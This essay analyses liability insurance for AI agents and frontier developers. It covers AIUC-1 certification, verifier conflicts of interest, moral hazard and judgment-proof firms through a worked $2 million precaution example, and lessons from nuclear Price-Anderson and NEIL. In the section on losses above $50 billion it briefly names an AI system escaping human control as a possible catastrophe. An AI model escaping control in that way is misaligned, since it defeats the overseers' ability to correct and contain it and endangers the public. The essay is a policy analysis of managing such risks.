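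The stronger legal protections could undermine insurers' role. In Ohio, an injured customer could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as lying to the verifier. A company with a verified agent would lose fewer lawsuits, and its liability insurer would pay fewer claims even if the agent caused as much harm as before. The insurer would have less reason to look for faults that the verifier had missed. Connecticut's weaker rule leaves companies with more liability, so it fits better with regulation by insurance.

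### Weak points

Vendors can make a certificate look broader than it is. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses what to certify. It could submit an agent that answers questions about baggage and then sell the airline another that issues refunds. A vendor that updates its agent every week would also release about 12 versions between quarterly tests.

The tests can lose value even when the vendor behaves honestly. Suppose an agent has 100 weaknesses, the first test finds 60, and the vendor fixes them. If AIUC repeated the same test, the agent would get a perfect score and still have 40 weaknesses. New test questions would help to find these. But according to Zeltser, a vendor can meet some requirements on safety and harm to society with documents alone, and new questions would not help with those requirements.

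Vendors also choose and pay their auditors. Zeltser warns that auditors competing for repeat business may promise a fast, easy process, as some have with SOC 2. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy* with 36 others, makes a similar objection to licensed verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling mortgage investments paid the agencies that rated those investments and could shop around for a generous rating.

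CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence, and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules would prevent some conflicts of interest, but the company would still choose and pay its verifier. Rating agencies had the same problem even though US regulators had designated approved agencies since 1975 and relied on their ratings in capital rules. A licensing body could reduce the conflict by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund.

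AIUC's founders argue that their insurance business corrects the incentive to certify too leniently, because claims on certified agents would cost AIUC money. But other insurers carry that risk, so AIUC would lose money mainly if those insurers ended the partnership or paid it less. That threat is serious for a young company but could take years to have an effect, while a vendor that fails certification can take its business elsewhere the same week.

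Vendors can already get AI cover from companies other than AIUC. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI, and answering them is cheaper and easier than undergoing thousands of simulated attacks. Silent cover has no AI conditions. Abraham and another law professor, Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that worries about a lack of AI insurance would prove exaggerated. If they are right, companies will get cover more easily, but AIUC will have less power to insist on its standard.

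As with cyber security, a premium discount alone may not cover the cost of meeting the standard. A vendor may need another reason to get certified, such as a large customer that requires it.

Model makers are the hardest companies for insurers to influence. A vendor can limit what its agent may delete, but it usually can't retrain the underlying model. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot get full insurance coverage, and both have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers. A captive uses its parent company's money, so it puts little independent pressure on the parent to reduce risk.

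Trout wants the law to require frontier AI developers to insure against catastrophes, and to bar them from using pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover. Trout prefers a mutual that the developers own together, like the nuclear industry's NEIL, so that each would pay for the others' carelessness. Trout does not expect this to happen without a mandate, so lawmakers would create the pressure on developers, and insurers would work out the details.

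### Do certified agents cause fewer losses?

AIUC-1 is still too new for certified agents to have much of a claims record. AIUC and its auditors instead emphasise evidence from tests.

A simple comparison of claims with and without certification would need thousands of customers. Suppose that 2% of companies using uncertified agents make a claim each year, and that certification halves the rate to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 2,300 companies in each group:

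n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

Even a clear difference might come from careful companies being more likely to seek certification, rather than from the standard itself. To test this, AIUC could choose at random which vendors must comply first when it adds a requirement, then compare their claims with those of the vendors still waiting. Comparing near misses could provide an earlier answer, because they are more common than claims. Connecticut has already commissioned the University of Connecticut to evaluate its pilot and recommend whether to make the programme permanent. The state could ask verified companies and a comparison group to report incidents in the same way from the first day.

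## Could insurance encourage careless deployment?

Insurance creates moral hazard, but an uninsured company may also be careless if it cannot pay for the harm it could cause.

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) set out the standard analysis. A person or firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages a court might order. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, and so has no more reason to be careful than if the harm were $30,000. Judgment-proof people and firms therefore take too few precautions and do too many risky things, since others bear much of the cost. They also have little reason to buy insurance. In this example, 70% of the premium for $100,000 of cover would pay for harm that the victims would otherwise have borne.

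### A $2 million precaution

Whether insurance encourages careless deployment depends heavily on the terms of the cover. In a hypothetical case, a firm's AI agents have a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss to outsiders, and a precaution costing $2 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would cut expected annual harm from $10 million to $5 million, so it is well worth its cost.

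But the firm has only $100 million of assets, so its own expected loss falls from $1 million to $0.5 million, and it will not spend $2 million to save $0.5 million. The table shows what happens under different kinds of insurance if premiums equal expected claims. The costs include the premium and the risk to the firm's own assets, but not the $2 million.

| Firm's cover | Expected yearly cost without the precaution | Expected yearly cost with it | Saving | Does the firm buy it? |
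|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | No |
| $1 billion, priced on the precaution | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | Yes |
| $100 million, priced on the precaution | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | No |
| $1 billion, from an insurer that cannot see the precaution | $10 million | $10 million | None | No |

Full cover gives the firm a financial reason to take the precaution if the insurer can see it and cut the premium for it. With only $100 million of cover, half of the saving comes from the lower premium and half from the reduced risk to the firm's own assets, which a $1 billion disaster would wipe out. The precaution pays for itself only once the firm's cover and assets total about $400 million. A law requiring $100 million of cover would therefore not change the firm's decision, but one requiring a little over $300 million would.

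An insurer that cannot observe the precaution charges $10 million whether or not the firm takes it, which removes even the small incentive the uninsured firm had. The firm would reject a $2 million precaution even without insurance. But it would buy a $300,000 precaution if uninsured and skip it if fully insured, which would double expected harm from $5 million to $10 million.

Insurance is more likely to encourage carelessness at firms that could have paid for the damage themselves. An uninsured firm with $10 billion of assets would buy the precaution because it would save the full $5 million. If it then took out $1 billion of cover from an insurer that could not see what it did, it would have no financial reason to keep the precaution.

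Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out a subtler effect of partial cover. If a disaster would bankrupt the firm with or without the policy, the policy does not protect the firm's assets, but the premium leaves it with slightly less to lose. In the example, a $1 million premium for $100 million of cover reduces the firm's stake from $100 million to $99 million, which hardly matters. The same policy could matter a great deal for a $50 million accident, because it would cover the entire loss.

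These calculations assume strict liability, under which the firm pays even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court counted the $2 million precaution as reasonable care, buying it would remove the firm's whole expected loss instead of half. The precaution would then pay for itself once a firm had $200 million in assets, instead of $400 million, but the firm with $100 million would still not buy it.

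### More agents and underpriced cover

Insurance can also increase harm by leading firms to deploy more agents, even if they run each one as carefully as before. In the simulation by Yuan and colleagues, about 13% more firms used AI when they could insure it. If every firm using AI caused the same amount of harm, total harm would also rise by about 13%.

Extra deployments can be worthwhile even if they cause more harm, provided they bring enough benefit. But suppose the firm with $100 million would earn $4 million a year from its agents. Uninsured, it expects to lose $1 million, so it deploys them, although the expected harm is $10 million. If it had to buy full cover, it would pay $10 million, or $7 million including the cost of the precaution if the insurer could see it. Either way, it would not deploy. Shavell notes that compulsory full cover can therefore correct how much risky activity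 firms undertake while making them less careful. Trout applies this to AI, suggesting that even a crude premium, based on a developer's size and the sectors it sells to, could discourage excessive deployment.

An insurer that charges too little undoes that correction. If competition pushed the premium for $1 billion of cover down to $3 million, the firm would deploy its agents after all, and the insurer would lose $7 million a year on average. Trout expects some underpricing if a law requires AI firms to buy cover but lets weak insurers sell it. Insurers would cut prices to win customers and collect claims data, and deal with losses as they came. They could charge too little for years without noticing.

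An insurer can also be judgment-proof. One with $200 million of capital cannot pay a $1 billion claim, so it may charge less for the policy than the risk warrants and leave the victims with the shortfall. Trout would accept only insurers with a high financial-strength rating, partly so that they could resist pressure from AI companies to charge too little.

### Evidence from drivers, fuel tanks and oil wells

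Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared US states between 1970 and 1998, when many made motor insurance compulsory. Their results suggest that wider insurance led to more traffic deaths. No-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for injuries they cause, also raised deaths by an estimated 6%. States chose when to pass these laws, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. Insurers in that period also had almost no way to monitor how customers drove.

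Michigan used to run a fund that paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks, without charging more for tanks that were likely to leak. After the state ended the fund, owners turned to private insurers, who did charge more for those tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in 2011 that the switch cut leaks by more than 20%, because owners closed or replaced their worst tanks. This is a favourable case for risk-based pricing, since an insurer can easily find out how old a tank is.

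Texas made oil and gas producers post bonds or similar guarantees against the cost of environmental damage, which some might otherwise have escaped paying. In a 2019 study of the rule, Judson Boomhower found that about 6% of producers left the market straight away. These were mostly small firms, and they were more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Pollution fell sharply. Trout cites the study as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes, though a bond is stricter than most insurance because the company that issues it can demand its money back from the producer.

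Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose. In 1990 Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small US corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. An AI company could do something similar by running its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with little money. Shavell suggests making parent companies liable in such cases, which would give them a reason to control what their subsidiaries do.

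The evidence suggests that insurance can make people less careful when its price doesn't depend on their behaviour, but also that uninsured firms with few assets can be less careful than insured ones.

### Can insurers keep customers careful?

Insurers reply that they limit cover through deductibles and exclusions, and that they monitor policyholders. These measures all reduce moral hazard to some extent.

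Deductibles work best for small, frequent losses. A company whose agent issues a wrong refund every week will fix the agent if the company has to pay for each refund itself. For the $1 billion disaster, a $10 million deductible would make the precaution worth only $50,000 a year to the firm (0.5% of $10 million). The deductible would have to be $400 million, more than the firm has, to justify spending the full $2 million.

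In the example, monitoring can solve the problem completely because it lets the insurer base the premium on whether the precaution is taken. Shavell points out that in practice, an insurer can more easily check whether a power company has installed a safety device than how well it trains its staff. Similarly, an insurer can test whether an AI agent has permission to delete live data, but it will struggle to find out whether the employee who approves the agent's requests reads them.

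Exclusions protect the insurer more than the public. If the policy excludes the $1 billion disaster, the firm is in the same position as if it were uninsured, so it will not buy the precaution. Its other cover may even help it run more agents. According to Trout, many existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

Customers can give vendors some reason to make their agents safer where insurers do not. A business that knows an agent is dangerous will pay less for it or buy another. For this reason, Shavell argues that compulsory insurance tends to be undesirable when a firm's only potential victims are its own well-informed customers. Strangers, such as a hospital that loses power because of someone else's agent, have no chance to choose a safer one. Trout draws the same distinction between customers and strangers.

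### Losses above $50 billion

Private insurers can cover only part of those losses. Trout and colleagues expect them to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cause less than about $50 billion in losses, and almost none for larger "societal-scale" events, such as a terrorist attack with an AI-designed disease or an AI system that escapes human control.

They call the figure a rule of thumb and illustrate it with past disasters. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, which is below the figure. They put the US cost of the September 2001 attacks at about $150 billion and that of COVID-19 at about $20 trillion. These totals include lost economic output, much of it uninsured. The direct loss of life and property in the 2001 attacks was about $56 billion in today's money, only just above the figure.

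Insurers can also pay more than $50 billion for a risk they understand. Hurricane Katrina cost private insurers over $60 billion in today's prices, spread over a great many policies. A single company can buy far less cover than that. Trout estimates that the largest corporate insurance programmes total no more than $20 billion. So the line for AI is better understood as a guess about insurers' willingness to cover an unfamiliar risk than as a limit on their money.

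Trout doubts that the largest AI companies would be judgment-proof against a $20 billion claim, since Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. But they could still be judgment-proof against a catastrophe. A company with $500 billion that could cause $5 trillion of harm would bear a tenth of the loss, the same share as the firm in the example. Much smaller losses would make smaller developers judgment-proof, because most of what they own is software and their skilled staff could leave.

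Governments would probably pay for some of the damage, as they did when insurers withdrew aviation cover in 2001. If companies count on this help, they have less reason to prepare. In an earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout argues that an explicit government insurance scheme could reduce this moral hazard by charging developers in advance for protection they may now expect for free.

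### How the nuclear industry shares its losses

The United States has had such a scheme for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers could supply only a fraction of the cover a severe accident might require. The Act required operators to carry insurance, added government cover above it and capped total liability. Victims of a serious release of radiation do not have to prove negligence, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) treats this strict liability as central to the arrangement.

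Trout and colleagues describe three layers. Operators first buy about $500 million of cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool in which many insurers each take a small share of the risk. If an accident costs more, all the country's reactor owners must contribute afterwards, up to a total of about $13 billion. They would pay this in yearly instalments, and it comes to roughly $137 million for each of about 95 reactors. The government backs the third layer, but for large reactors the law no longer promises a fixed sum and instead commits Congress to review the accident and decide how to compensate the victims.

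An operator that causes an accident pays only about 1% of the $13 billion layer for each reactor it owns, and other operators pay the rest. This weakens its own incentive to be careful but gives every other operator a reason to monitor it.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 revealed a different gap in insurance. The insurance pool paid about $71 million for legal costs and claims from the public. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion, but the owner had only $300 million of property insurance. Other operators realised that they too could lose a plant without enough cover, so they created NEIL to provide it and INPO to inspect the plants. Power companies lend engineers to INPO, so people who run one plant help to inspect others.

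NEIL insures its members' own plants, not the public's losses. Its inspections therefore protect the operators' money, which gives operators a stronger reason to cooperate than a capped liability would. An AI developer may have less of its own property at risk, since its model could cause a disaster elsewhere and leave its data centres intact.

INPO has also needed help from the regulator. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping in the control room and shut the plant down. INPO then pressed the owner's board to act, and the company's top executives left.

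Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents have since become much rarer and that nuclear insurers now keep more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers. Federal regulators also tightened their rules after 1979, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurance. Trout and colleagues credit nuclear insurers with "remarkably accurate" pricing since at least the 1970s, but one partial meltdown at a US commercial plant in that time is too little evidence to judge whether insurers have priced a much worse accident correctly.

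### Is the liability cap a subsidy?

Economists disagree about how much the nuclear industry benefits from the cap on its liability. The benefit is the expected cost of damage above the cap, which operators would otherwise have to insure or risk paying themselves. If a reactor has a 1 in 1 million chance each year of an accident that exceeds the cap by $100 billion, the cap is worth $100,000 a year to the reactor's owner. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the cap is worth $10 million a year.

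Published estimates vary almost as widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the benefit at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules then in force. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000. For a large reactor that generates 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the higher figure is about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour and the lower one is less than a hundredth of a cent. There have been too few severe accidents to determine from accident records which estimate is closer.

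Trout and colleagues point out that the government has made a modest net profit on Price-Anderson, because operators paid fees for its protection and no accident has used up the private layers of coverage. That profit doesn't show that the fees matched the risk, since any insurer makes a profit until it has a claim.

The fees also did little for safety. According to *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, the government set them by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so a badly run plant paid the same as a well-run one of the same size. Like a premium from an insurer that cannot see precautions, the fee did not reward operators for taking them. Such a premium can still discourage the risky activity itself, but the fee was probably too low to discourage anyone from building a reactor.

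### What could work for AI?

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, bases the case for compulsory cover on the nuclear example and would combine such cover with clear liability and ordinary regulation. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a nuclear accident happens at a known site with a known operator, while *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes even over what counts as an "AI incident". An attack using a disease designed partly with a chatbot might also involve a laboratory, a DNA supplier and years of published research.

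Compulsory cover makes developers more careful only if the limit is high and the insurer can judge their precautions. Trout rejects a broad requirement for many AI firms to carry about $100 million each, the limit that fails in the example. Trout would instead make a few leading developers buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, without the usual exclusions. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and few would offer much more than $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. That could discourage some deployment, but it would reward developers for taking precautions only if insurers charged safer developers less.

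An alternative to requiring insurance is to require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell shows that this can be better when insurers cannot observe care, because a firm with its own money at stake stays careful. In the example, a minimum of $400 million would be enough to make the precaution worth buying, but it would also shut out the firm with $100 million, even if its agents were worth $20 million a year and it was willing to pay the full $7 million for insurance and the precaution. The largest AI companies would already meet any such requirement.

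A developers' mutual could supply more cover than ordinary insurers will, and its members would understand the technology. If five developers shared losses equally, each would pay a fifth of the cost of any member's disaster, including its own. They would have good reason to inspect each other, but less reason to be careful than a company that paid for its own disasters in full. AI developers also compete fiercely, while most nuclear operators served separate regions when they founded INPO. A developer may not want a rival's engineers to examine its unreleased model. Trout proposes that, if the industry could not agree on a mutual, insurers be threatened with having to provide the cover through a joint pool, which would probably charge more and do less to prevent losses.

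Under Gabriel Weil's proposal, as Trout and colleagues summarise it, courts would award larger punitive damages for near misses to reflect how bad they could have been, so the proposal does not depend on a catastrophe happening first. For example, if a developer's agents have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If the same flaws also have a 2% chance each year of causing a smaller accident, damages of $5 billion per smaller accident ($100 million ÷ 0.02) would make the developer face the full expected cost.

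Large punitive damages for near misses would give a developer a strong reason to fix flaws that cause both near misses and catastrophes, but also a strong reason to hide near misses. They would do little about dangers that produce no warning. A small developer could not pay $5 billion, and some states would not let its insurer pay punitive damages for it. If the near miss caused $10 million of damage, a $5 billion award would be 500 times the actual harm. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, although courts may consider harm that nearly happened. Other scholars want to limit punitive damages for AI to make the risk easier to insure.

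Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry, though they provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Investors who buy a bond receive a high rate of interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. A trust holds the money, so the bond can pay even if the disaster has bankrupted insurers. Some researchers hope that the interest rate would show how dangerous investors think a developer is. If the rate fell when a developer took more care, the bond would encourage precautions as a well-priced premium does. But investors know little about what happens inside AI companies, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge, and might charge careful and careless developers much the same.

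A government backstop could cover losses that no private arrangement can pay for, but it is the easiest remedy to get wrong. Trout and colleagues describe the US terrorism insurance programme, which began after the 2001 attacks, as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. A fee would help only if it varied with safety. The AI equivalent of the nuclear fee might be a charge based on computing power, which would discourage large models but not carelessness. Governments could set a better fee by using classified tests of dangerous abilities, which no private insurer can run. Developers and insurers would also need to pay the first losses themselves, so that they still had money at risk.

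Lawmakers have so far focused on disclosure. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, the same year. Neither law requires insurance. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, half the cost of the precaution in the example.

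Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law, which would make carelessness more expensive. The RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits over AI tools that professionals use, if the developers published certain information about the tools. That would make the tools easier to insure but give developers and their insurers less reason to prevent harm.

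From 9 December 2026, European Union member states must apply a revised directive that holds software makers liable, without proof of negligence, if a defective product injures someone or destroys personal property or data. The directive does not require them to buy insurance, so a small developer could still cause far more harm than it could pay for.
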